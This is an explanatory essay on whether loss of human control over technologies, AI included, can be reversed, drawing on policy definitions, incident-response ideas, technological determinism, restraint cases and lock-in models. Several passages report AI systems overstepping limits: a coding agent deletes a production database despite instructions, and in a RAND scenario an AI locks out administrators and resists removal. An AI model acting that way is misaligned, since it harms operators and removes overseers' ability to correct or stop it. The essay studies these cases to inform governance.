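# Whether Loss of Human Control over Technological Systems Can Be Reversed

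## What it means to have, lose and regain control

A person or group loses control of a technological system when its effects matter to them but they can no longer direct or stop it. A truck skidding on a wet road is an everyday example. For a few seconds, the truck does not respond to the steering wheel. Usually the tyres grip again, the driver slows down and the goods arrive a little late. Sometimes the truck crashes and the driver can no longer deliver the goods.

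People have lost control of power grids, financial markets and computer worms, and have sometimes regained it. Recent discussion has centred on artificial intelligence (AI), an old worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific evidence review that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, all raised it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss of control is now one of four systemic risks that developers of general-purpose AI have to assess under the European Union's Code of Practice, a guiding document for them.

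Whether people can regain control of a technological system depends on the system and on what counts as control. Researchers do not agree on a definition.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

In control engineering, the aim is to make an output behave as desired by manipulating an input. This description fits a thermostat or a nuclear reactor, but a school teacher or a governing party can also be in control without having a specific input to adjust. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) therefore define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. A lottery winner does not control the draw either, because they could not win reliably.

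The definition separates the *entity*, which sets a goal, from the *system* it uses to achieve that goal. A delivery company is an entity, and its system consists of trucks, drivers, routes and bonuses. A driver is also an entity, with a smaller system of his own. Chin and colleagues write the relation as a function, where f(g, s) = yes if system s can reliably achieve goal g. An entity controls g as long as at least one system available to it can reliably achieve g. It may control one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other.

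In this notation, the entity can regain control by repairing the system it had, finding a different one that works, or replacing g with a goal it can still reach. Replacing the goal is often the easiest option, but it requires scrutiny because any entity can appear to be in control if it lowers its goals enough.

An entity needs four things to stay in control on this account, and each of them can fail.

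Having control includes being able to set goals and change them. A patient in a coma cannot set goals, and a parliament too divided to pass any bill is in a similar position. A more common failure is being unable to change a goal that no longer makes sense. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. Taking another road or a later flight would save the holiday. If the tourist insists on the original route, they miss the flight and lose the holiday, so failing to change a minor goal defeats a much more important one.

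A control loop works only if the system repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, and a failure in any part of this process can cause a loss of control. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the aircraft then crashed. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. A driver can also see an obstacle and correctly decide to brake, but hit it because the brakes have failed.

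**Requisite variety**, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, means that a system has enough capacity to counter the disturbances its environment can produce. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Speed is part of capacity, so a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year lacks it too. A system also may not use all the capacity it has. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, and when an incident occurred outside them, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. The number of disturbances also matters, since a missile defence that can shoot down any single missile may still fail against a thousand at once.

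**Aligned subsystems.** The parts of a system must not work against its overall goal. They can do so through misconduct, as when a driver steals the load, but also when nobody misbehaves. Two booksellers on Amazon used repricing systems that reacted to each other and drove the price of one book above $23 million, a price at which nobody could sell it. In safety engineering, control means keeping a system within set safety limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and similarly argues that a system can become dangerous even when every component does exactly what its designers intended.

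The last two requirements conflict. Strict rules keep a company's drivers aligned with its aims but leave them fewer options when a road closes. Giving the drivers more freedom solves that problem but creates new ways for them to diverge from those aims. Chin and colleagues conclude that absolute control does not exist, and that an entity often has to give up control at a low level to keep it at a higher one.

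Some social theorists would reject this approach. Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system or a public debate, not command it, so there was never any control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods these critics recommend, such as observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, amount to control under the broader definition. That seems right, but the definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two observers with different standards can look at the same events and disagree about whether anyone lost control.

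### Definitions that settle the question in advance

Under this broad definition, people lose control often and in small ways. Most definitions written for AI policy are narrower, and they differ over whether a loss of control must be hard to reverse. The four that matter most here come from different sources. The first is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the second is in the EU's Code of Practice, which Barrett and colleagues quote. The third comes from an emergency-preparedness study by RAND, an American research organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote it in their review of definitions. The fourth is in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up after a scientific meeting in May 2026.

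| Definition | What has to happen | What it requires about recovery |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" | Regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Nothing |
| RAND | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Nothing |
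| Singapore Consensus 2026, Bengio and colleagues | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control, either because people passively cede it or because the systems undermine it | "No clear path to regaining control" |

Suppose an AI system ignores its instructions and engineers switch it off ten minutes later at little cost. Under the first and last definitions, this is not a loss of control. Those definitions cover only cases where recovery is extremely expensive, unclear or impossible, so their wording determines whether loss of control is reversible before anyone has examined a case. The EU and RAND definitions leave the question open.

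Stix and colleagues describe a real case on which the definitions differ. A coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The EU definition, read literally, covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system. A definition that requires recovery to be hard excludes it, since people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues reject the literal reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Other texts define the term even more broadly or more narrowly. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, while the Gladstone Action Plan, a policy proposal, applies the term only to a system that "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

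The wording has also changed since the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus still uses it. That phrase describes what people know, so it could apply to a team that has no plan yet but soon finds an easy one. The 2026 phrase describes how hard the recovery is, and it covers recoveries that are possible but very costly. Stix and colleagues had questioned whether the older text included those.

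The 2026 definition uses "or" to join two very different conditions: recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this distinction the first division of his scheme for responding to AI incidents. A response plan is worth having if recovery is extremely costly, but only prevention helps if it is impossible. Preparation can change which condition applies. For example, a physical shutdown switch built into energy infrastructure beforehand may turn an impossible recovery into a costly one. Whether a loss of control is irreversible, in the strict sense of impossible to undo by any available means, therefore depends partly on what means people have prepared. Gruetzemacher also notes that situations beyond recovery would vary in severity, and that not all would end in catastrophe.

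In practice, it may be hard to tell when a loss of control stops being reversible. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has proposed five severity levels for warning signs of AI loss of control. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the scheme, explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still, in theory, reverse the situation. At level 4, their ability to change course starts to break down. This breakdown is gradual, and officials would have to judge it while it was happening.

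### How severe, and how hard to stop

Stix and colleagues try to organize the definitions by placing incidents on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing further harmful actions by the AI system and stopping the process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway. Persistence does not include the difficulty of repairing harm already done, which would be like standing the fallen dominoes up again.

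The two axes yield three categories:

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, and Stix and colleagues do not regard it as loss of control proper.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, potentially at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* covers events of maximum severity that nobody can ever reverse, such as human extinction.

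To see where the literature falls, the team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four governance definitions. Only 12 contained enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. For half of these the team found a published estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other half it made rough calculations of its own. It then converted each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

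score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That figure is the US government's 2011 threshold of $1 billion for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion in damage and scores 71, so none is a deviation. Eight are bounded losses of control, and the four that describe human extinction count as strict.

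Stix and colleagues' graph plots the severity and persistence of 12 scenarios, but they had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them close enough in these 12 cases. Using one estimate for both seriously limits what the graph can show about reversal, because the informative cases lie off the diagonal, such as a disaster that does enormous damage in an hour and then stops, or a modest harm that nobody can ever end. The empty deviation category is also weak evidence. Stix and colleagues infer from it that "loss of control" does not refer to small events, but people who write AI scenarios have little reason to write trivial ones. The categories are still useful as vocabulary, but the positions of the 12 points are little help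 in judging how reversible any of the scenarios would be.

### Four tests of regained control

Knowing how hard it is to stop an incident still does not tell anyone when it is over. Computer security has a working answer. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as Gruetzemacher summarises it, takes responders from preparation and detection through containment, eradication and recovery to a review afterwards. Containment, eradication and recovery each supply a test, and the ability to re-set goals, which Chin and colleagues require of anyone in control, supplies one more:

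1. The harm has stopped.
2. Its cause is gone, so that the harm does not return.
3. The service that people need works again.
4. People can again set a new course.

The four tests combine ideas from these sources, none of which sets out all four. They also extend guidance for computer incidents to markets, technologies and institutions. Each test can be met partly or temporarily, so the verdict will often be "mostly" or "for now".

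CyberChain Reaction, a RAND scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss as a case of bounded loss of control, shows why passing the first test is not enough. An AI system locks human administrators out of the infrastructure behind critical services, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People then pull the affected systems offline, which passes the first test because the AI can no longer act through them. But the AI resists removal, so the second test fails, and reconnecting the machines would restore its access. Gruetzemacher makes the general point that relaxing containment without eliminating the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment. Failing the second test also causes the other tests to fail. The hospitals cannot have their systems back until someone has cleaned them, and until then the administrators' only safe option is to leave the machines off.

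The second test is also the hardest to apply, because people can describe the cause of one event in several ways. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Chin and colleagues observe that one can call this insufficient variety, since the seal could not cope with the temperature, or misalignment, since the goal of launching quickly conflicted with that of launching safely. A better seal removes the cause under the first description, but under the second, the pressure to launch remains and will lead to the failure of another weak part.

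The third test keeps people from counting as back in control just because they have lowered their goals. For example, people who have stopped expecting a service to return may meet the letter of the definition even though they still lack the service.

A fourth test is useful even after the service is running again, because the service may have returned on terms that nobody can change later. Gruetzemacher argues that the quality of a recovery depends on its speed and on whether it preserves people's strategic options and the continuity of government. How much weight the fourth test deserves depends on how one views loss of control, and Barrett and colleagues report disagreement about this. The more common view treats loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, which makes the test a safeguard against the next incident. Others hold that losing control is a harm in itself. On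 that view, a society with excellent services that it cannot alter has already been harmed.

### Whose control

All four tests must be applied from the standpoint of a particular person or group. A driver who steals a truckload of goods has full control of the truck, while the company has lost control of it. Chin and colleagues therefore treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level. Their largest example is the Titanic. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, in which case the crew would have lost control of the compartments but kept control of the voyage. The collision flooded five. The captain lost the ship and his life, while some passengers survived and reached America late and without their luggage.

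Definitions of loss of control over AI imply an answer to whose control counts, usually without discussion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost only when a system is outside "anyone's" control, so a model that one company directs firmly does not qualify, however little say its users or the public have. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control explicitly from the developer's perspective, as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Under their definition, control is intact even if only the developer can steer the system.

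The same incident can therefore end in recovery for some people and not for others. When a government cuts power and networks to stop a rogue AI (one running outside the control of its developer and its operator), the government regains the ability to stop the system, but households and hospitals lose electricity. Gruetzemacher warns that a large enough shutdown would affect life-support equipment. The company that built the model may later repair it and put it back on the market. The government and the company can then both decide what to do next, while the public may have no more influence over the system than it had during the incident.

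The gap can open without an incident. Bengio and colleagues, who discuss personal autonomy in a separate chapter from loss of control, describe it as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. This is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control, applied to one person. Someone who comes to rely on an AI system for judgements they once made themselves can lose some of that ability while the system's operator remains in complete control of it.

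## The argument that technology as a whole escapes human control

The operator of an AI system decides what the system is for, even when its users have lost some say over their own lives. Several twentieth-century writers argued that nobody has comparable control over technology as a whole. Inventors, companies and governments each control some part of it, but in these writers' view, none of them chose the overall direction their efforts produce. Philosophers call the general idea *technological determinism*, meaning that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. If this is true, regaining control of any single technology would matter little, because the rest would continue in the same direction.

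Determinists can mean either that nobody chose the overall direction of technical change or that nobody could change it. The first claim can be true without the second, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, nobody plans the path that thousands of walkers wear across a field, but a single fence can move it.

### Ellul's argument

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most uncompromising case. Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, a book that first appeared in French in 1954, is concerned with *technique*, meaning any standardised method that people adopt because it is the most efficient. Machines are techniques in this sense, and so are propaganda, vocational guidance and the administration of a modern state. His argument runs roughly as follows:

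1. In every field, people compare methods by their measurable results and look for the one best way to get something done.
2. Once they have measured the results, they have nothing left to choose. They can only adopt the most efficient method, and a machine could make the same selection.
3. Each technique needs others in order to work. Factories need concentrated populations, transport and planning, so techniques spread from one area of life into the next.
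4. As the means multiply, people lose sight of the ends that the means were supposed to serve. That leaves them no standard outside technique by which to judge it.
5. Any remedy effective enough to work has to be a technique itself.
6. Technique therefore grows by its own logic of efficiency, and "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

Ellul defends the fifth premise by rejecting the remedies others had proposed. Some engineers wanted self-correcting machines to mediate between people and their technical surroundings, which he regards as more technique. Others wanted to give society a new goal. He replies that engineers can only aim at a goal they can calculate, so they would have to measure human needs and leave out whatever they could not measure. Some humanists and Communists expected people to take charge of technique, and he dismisses them as idealists.

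The second premise is the weakest. "Most efficient" has no meaning until someone decides what to count. A cheap steam boiler may use little fuel but explode more often, and whether it is better depends on how much its buyers care about explosions. Ellul's own history shows people making such decisions. In the chapter on how technique came to dominate Europe, he gives the main role to special interests. The French revolutionary state developed industrial and political techniques as weapons against its enemies, and the bourgeoisie developed others for profit. James Watt had perfected his steam engine but was facing ruin when the businessman Matthew Boulton saw what it could earn. As late as 1848, workers were demanding that machinery be suppressed. On Ellul's account, they changed sides because Marx convinced them that machines could liberate them, and because daily life then improved. This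 describes a very broad agreement in favour of technique, which people reached for reasons and can withdraw from if they find reasons to do so.

The fifth premise has the opposite problem, since no event could refute it. If a safety law succeeds, Ellul can count the law as another technique. Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, a society that reliably reaches the goals it sets is in control, whatever methods it uses. To deny this, Ellul must rely on his fourth premise, that people have stopped setting the goals.

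### Drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed that part of the argument more carefully in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He accepts that people make real choices and that markets influence what gets invented. Someone is at the wheel, he writes, but the relation between car and driver is not what people assume.

His term *technological drift* refers to change that results from many separate innovations, each adopted for a narrow purpose, whose combined effects nobody anticipated. He illustrates it with a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and in the 1960s the herders chose to adopt the machines because they were faster than skis and dogsleds. The change had other effects that nobody had chosen.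 Herders could round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people, and the reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. A highly equal society very quickly divided into rich and poor.

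Winner argues that such cases reveal a weakness in interest-group politics, which assumes that people know when their interests are at stake. A herder who would later lose his livelihood had no reason to organise against snowmobiles when they arrived, and afterwards he could only ask for compensation. Ignorance is only part of Winner's explanation. People also expect a new technology to do more than its makers planned, and they accept the extra harms for the sake of the extra benefits. Anyone could have foreseen that cities would grow louder, for example, but nobody limited the noise. This kind of drift is partly neglect, which is easier to correct than people's inability to predict the future.

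The *technological imperative* applies after people choose a technology, when they must also supply whatever it needs to work. A car needs factories, repair shops, fuel and roads, and a society in which most people drive has to maintain all of them. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on the same process in the industrial revolution. Textile machinery created a demand for steam engines, the engines needed coal and iron, and moving these goods required railways, which used still more iron. Once people depend on the result for food or heat, anyone who opposes the next power station seems irrational. The necessity is still conditional, because it holds only as long as people keep the original technology.

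Winner's most original idea is *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the American college entrance examination. Examiners used multiple-choice questions because computers could score the answers, and high-school students spent much of their final year practising for them. Essays did not count, and teachers warned that schools would stop requiring writing. The test was meant to measure education but had started to determine what schools taught. Another example is NASA, which needed something else to do after landing astronauts on the Moon. It proposed a space shuttle, colonies on asteroids and missions to several planets. According to Winner, the underlying argument for each proposal was that the country should not let its aerospace team fall apart.

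In reverse adaptation, people change their goals to suit a technological system without noticing. This is a serious problem for any account of how people could regain control, because those who have come to want what the system provides would report that it serves them well.

Winner tends to write as if systems pursued goals. But in the NASA case, managers and contractors asked for new missions, with support from cities that depended on aircraft jobs. Described this way, reverse adaptation looks much like lobbying, which can fail. Winner includes the SST, a planned American supersonic airliner, among his examples of projects that the industry needed more than the nation did. But Congress had cut off the SST's funding in 1971, six years before his book appeared.

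### Taking systems apart to learn what they do

Winner doubted that better forecasts and new regulations would be enough, since regulators often end up serving the industries they oversee. He proposed that people deliberately and temporarily take technological systems apart to learn what those systems do for them and to them, an approach he called *epistemological Luddism*. The original Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, had asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. Winner wanted to keep asking these questions without smashing machines. In a response to a prize lecture by Winner, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann traces the idea to the political and artistic modernism of the twentieth century (Nordmann, in *Epistemological Luddism*).

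In the simplest version, a group agrees in advance to live without a device such as the television or the car for a set period. Its members record the discomforts and needs that appear, as a doctor would with a patient in withdrawal, and then decide whether to take the device back and on what terms. People who want to reform a school or a factory could disconnect important links in its organisation and study the results, which Winner admitted would probably include chaos. He thought the most significant option was to stop repairing large systems as they break down.

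To use the method, people need the authority to switch the system off, another way to meet urgent needs in the meantime, and enough agreement that those who keep the technology do not gain at the expense of those who give it up. They rarely have all three. A household can meet these conditions for a television, but they are nearly impossible to meet for a city's electricity supply, and Winner rules out any act that would endanger life. His method therefore works best on technologies that people could have given up anyway, and worst on those that worried him most. He concedes that many of his ideas will seem impractical.

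He also lists, almost apologetically, some design principles. A technology should be understandable to ordinary people, be easy to alter, and create as little dependence as possible. These principles are more useful than the dismantling. If engineers build a system so that others can change it later, people have a better chance of passing the fourth test of regained control, the ability to set a new course.

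### Who shapes a technology, and when

A group of sociologists rejected determinism. The best known are Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, whom Zachary (2014), in *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, describes as fellow travellers of the historian Thomas Hughes. In their *social constructivist* account, different groups see different problems in the same object, and its design settles only when enough of them accept one solution. Their main case is the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men valued the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and danger, while many women and older riders saw a machine likely to throw them over the handlebars. Makers offered air-filled tyres to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists did not care about vibration and became interested only when the tyres began to win races. Low bicycles with air-filled tyres then became standard. Engineering limited what could work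 but did not determine whose problem the makers would solve, which directly answers Ellul's second premise.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg extended the argument from design to politics. He takes determinism to claim that technical progress follows a single track and that institutions must adapt to whatever a technology requires, as travellers had to buy watches once railways ran to timetables. He disputes the first claim with the example of Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French telephone service introduced in the 1980s to provide information and that users turned into a popular messaging system. His example against the second is the British Factory Acts. Opponents warned that the Acts' limits on child labour would ruin industry, but industry adapted to them. Feenberg concludes that people outside the technical professions can reshape technologies, a process he calls democratic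 rationalisation.

Both examples are convincing, but they do not fully answer Winner, because snowmobile makers never had to satisfy the Skolt families who lost their herds. People may also have more control over the form a technology takes than over whether it appears. The essay *Are Technologies Inevitable* points out that inventions can combine in an enormous number of ways and that an early lead often depends on chance. It also considers that few of these combinations may be useful, in which case inventors who started from different places would end up with similar things.

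Hughes took a middle position, which he called *technological momentum*. He held that society and technology shape each other, but that the balance shifts as a system ages. People can steer a young system, but as it grows it acquires trained staff, suppliers, customers, laws and invested money, which make it harder to redirect. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) discusses his main example, from *Networks of Power* (1983). The same inventions were available everywhere in the 1880s, but politics led to different systems. London got dozens of small, incompatible utilities because its local authorities guarded their independence, while one company came to supply Chicago.

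In an earlier study, Hughes describes a later stage of momentum. Before the First World War, chemical engineers in Germany learned to make ammonia at high pressure. They then used the same skills and equipment to make methanol, and later to make petrol from coal. By 1933 their employer, IG Farben, had invested so heavily in synthetic petrol that it agreed to a contract with the Nazi government that guaranteed sales of the fuel. This resembles reverse adaptation, but Hughes identifies the people and investments behind it.

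Momentum accounts for much of the disagreement, because constructivists often study technologies before the design has settled, while determinists tend to look at large systems already in place. Momentum also implies the timing problem that the British writer David Collingridge made famous, in which the effects of a technology become clear only when it has become hard to change. Change is still possible at that stage, however. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's sequence beyond momentum in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, adding later phases in which people rearrange a mature system, fight over it or let it decline.

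### Technologies that people declined or held back

If nobody could change the direction of technology, people would never have turned down a technology that offered them a great deal. Two research projects have looked for such cases. One is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by the research group AI Impacts, which collects cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it out of concern about harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine (Korzekwa 2023, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*).

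In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, discusses strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. He has counted about 160 candidate cases and warns that many need much more investigation. He explains in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* that he does not yet endorse restraint as a policy for AI, but he thinks it deserves study.

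**Solar geoengineering** would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with sulphate particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested it in 1974, and the chemist Paul Crutzen revived discussion of it in 2006. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. People have held the technology back mainly by limiting research. Many scientists opposed even small experiments, and without experiments no government had a tested method to adopt. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to check its equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council and environmental groups objected, the flight did not take place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The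 restraint has never been complete, and in 2022 a small American company began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, although in quantities far too small to affect the climate.

Nuclear power in the United States is a better test of momentum, because by the early 1970s it had government support, large manufacturers and dozens of reactors in operation or under construction. American utilities nevertheless cancelled more than a hundred of the reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered between 1975 and 1978. Public opposition grew stronger after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, but utilities had already begun cancelling orders. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, interest rates were high, and construction costs had risen, partly because regulators demanded more safety measures. No reactor ordered after 1978 was completed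 until two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024.

Because this expansion stopped, the country burned more coal and gas than it would have with more reactors, and the resulting air pollution also kills people. The recovery of control was partial, since the existing reactors kept supplying about a fifth of American electricity. But a large and well-connected industry did stop growing, which is impossible according to Ellul's argument.

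Critics can object that some of these cases involve no restraint. Early electric cars may have lost to petrol cars because of poor batteries rather than any decision by society. The American nuclear case is open to the same objection, since utilities had financial reasons to cancel plants. But voters and regulators had chosen the safety rules that raised the plants' costs.

A more serious objection is that these technologies offered little advantage to anyone who abandoned restraint while others kept to it. AI Impacts' definition refers to the value of having a technology, which is different from the advantage of having it when a rival does not. Geoengineering could be worth trillions, but a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its competitors too. France built a largely nuclear electricity system while the United States stopped ordering reactors, but this gave France no decisive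 power over anyone. A company that used human challenge trials to test its vaccine sooner would have gained a real lead, but regulators could remove that advantage by refusing to let it sell the vaccine.

Biological weapons had no such gatekeeper. The United States renounced them in 1969, and many countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It believed it would gain from breaking the treaty, and no inspector could stop it.

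Restraint can also weaken as incentives grow. In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, announced that it would restart the reactor to supply power for Microsoft's data centres. The cases are therefore good evidence that people can turn down a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that they can turn down one that would put them ahead of a rival. They also cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because neither project set out to count the times people gave in.

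### Which claim survives

The claim that nobody chose the overall direction of technical change still stands. Nobody intended the combined results of the car, the factory and the computerised examination, and in the Skolt case nobody intended the results of a single vehicle. The constructivists do not dispute this, since they show that groups choose particular designs, which is compatible with no group having chosen the overall direction.

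The American airliner and the unbuilt reactors are sound enough counterexamples to refute the general law that nobody could change the course of technology. A limited version remains plausible. Each of these decisions concerned a single technology, and none shows anyone steering technology as a whole. People are also much less likely to stop a technology when each user or country that gives it up falls behind those that keep it, unless some authority can bind them all.

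Belief in determinism can make change less likely. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A legislator who thinks a technology is unstoppable has no reason to draft a law against it, and the lack of a law then looks like evidence that the technology was unstoppable.

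## How technologies become too costly to replace

It is hard for legislators to decide when to try to stop a technology, because early on nobody knows what harm it will do, and later it is expensive to change. Collingridge (1980) called this the *dilemma of control* in *The social control of technology*.

The dilemma arises because a technology becomes better understood over time but also more entrenched. Entrenchment is the growth of investment, habits and interests around a technology, and it is the main source of what Hughes called technological momentum. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises the role of interests, because groups that come to benefit from a technology's continued use obstruct the controls that better knowledge would justify.

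Collingridge's example was lead in petrol. From the 1920s, refiners added a lead compound to stop fuel from igniting too early in the engine. This let carmakers build higher-compression engines that needed the treated fuel, and refiners built plants that relied on the additive. By the 1970s there was strong evidence that lead harmed children's brains, but removing it meant changing both the refineries and the engines. Countries still removed it, mostly by waiting for old cars to wear out. In the United States, most new cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The reversal took almost half a century and could not undo the harm to children who grew up in the meantime.

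### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised people to assume that they would sometimes be wrong, and to prefer choices with these properties:

- *Corrigibility.* People can find out quickly and cheaply that a decision was a mistake, and can put it right before it does much damage.
- *Controllability.* The operators of a system can change its behaviour at low cost when it surprises them.
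- *Flexibility.* A choice leaves other options open. An office that lets AI systems make its decisions, for instance, stays flexible only while some of its staff can still make them.
- *Insensitivity to error.* The result is still tolerable if the assumptions behind the choice turn out to be false.

He treated the first three as different descriptions of the same aim. Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts. It can order one large power station for $1 billion, or build ten small ones over several years for $120 million each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost $200 million more in total. If demand grows by only half as much, the company can stop after five, having spent $600 million instead of $1 billion. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is greater than one in three.

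Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs extra. It is harder to say how much extra to pay, because the calculation above needs a probability and he was writing about situations in which nobody has one. His advice works well for choosing between options with similar costs, but it helps much less when the flexible option is far more expensive, as it often is for railways or power grids.

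The advice also doesn't specify for whom a decision should be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his work with responsibility and accountability in mind. Both matter in the case of the electricity company, whose managers can correct a mistake by closing a power station, while the town that grew up around the station may have no way to correct anything.

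### How a market locks in

Collingridge wrote mostly about deliberate decisions by governments and companies. A technology can also become entrenched when thousands of people each make a small, sensible choice. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and in a 1989 journal article.

The model works as follows:

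1. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users. People arrive one at a time, choose one of the two and keep it.
2. Half of the people naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The order in which they arrive is random, like a series of coin tosses.
3. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Every existing user adds an amount r to its value.
4. For a person who prefers A, the two technologies have stand-alone values of a and b, where a is larger than b. If A already has n_A users and B has n_B, this person gets a + r·n_A from choosing A and b + r·n_B from choosing B.
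5. The person therefore chooses B, against their own taste, once n_B − n_A is greater than (a − b)/r.

Railways illustrate one source of r. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it, since trains can then run from one line to another. Other technologies become more useful as makers learn from experience, or as repair shops and trained workers become easier to find.

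With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, the threshold is a lead of (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20 users. If B has 51 users and A has 30, a person who prefers A gets 10 + 3 = 13 from A and 8 + 5.1 = 13.1 from B, and so chooses B.

Now suppose that the people who prefer B value it at 10 and A at 8. While neither technology leads by more than 20 users, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead is a random walk, moving up or down by one at random with each arrival. When either technology gets 21 users ahead, both kinds of people start to choose it, and its lead can only grow.

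The market cannot stay between these limits forever. From any position inside them, 41 arrivals of the same kind in a row would end the contest, and an endless series of coin tosses must eventually produce such a run. The contest usually ends much sooner, after an average of 21² = 441 arrivals. A and B are equally likely to win, and even someone who knew everybody's tastes perfectly could not predict which one will.

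The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose the people who prefer B value it at 14 and A at 10, while the others still value B at 8 and A at 10. The average stand-alone value would be 11 if everyone used B and 10 if everyone used A. People who prefer B now keep choosing it until A leads by more than 40, which makes A less likely to win. A still wins about one time in three (21/62), even though nobody has chosen foolishly.

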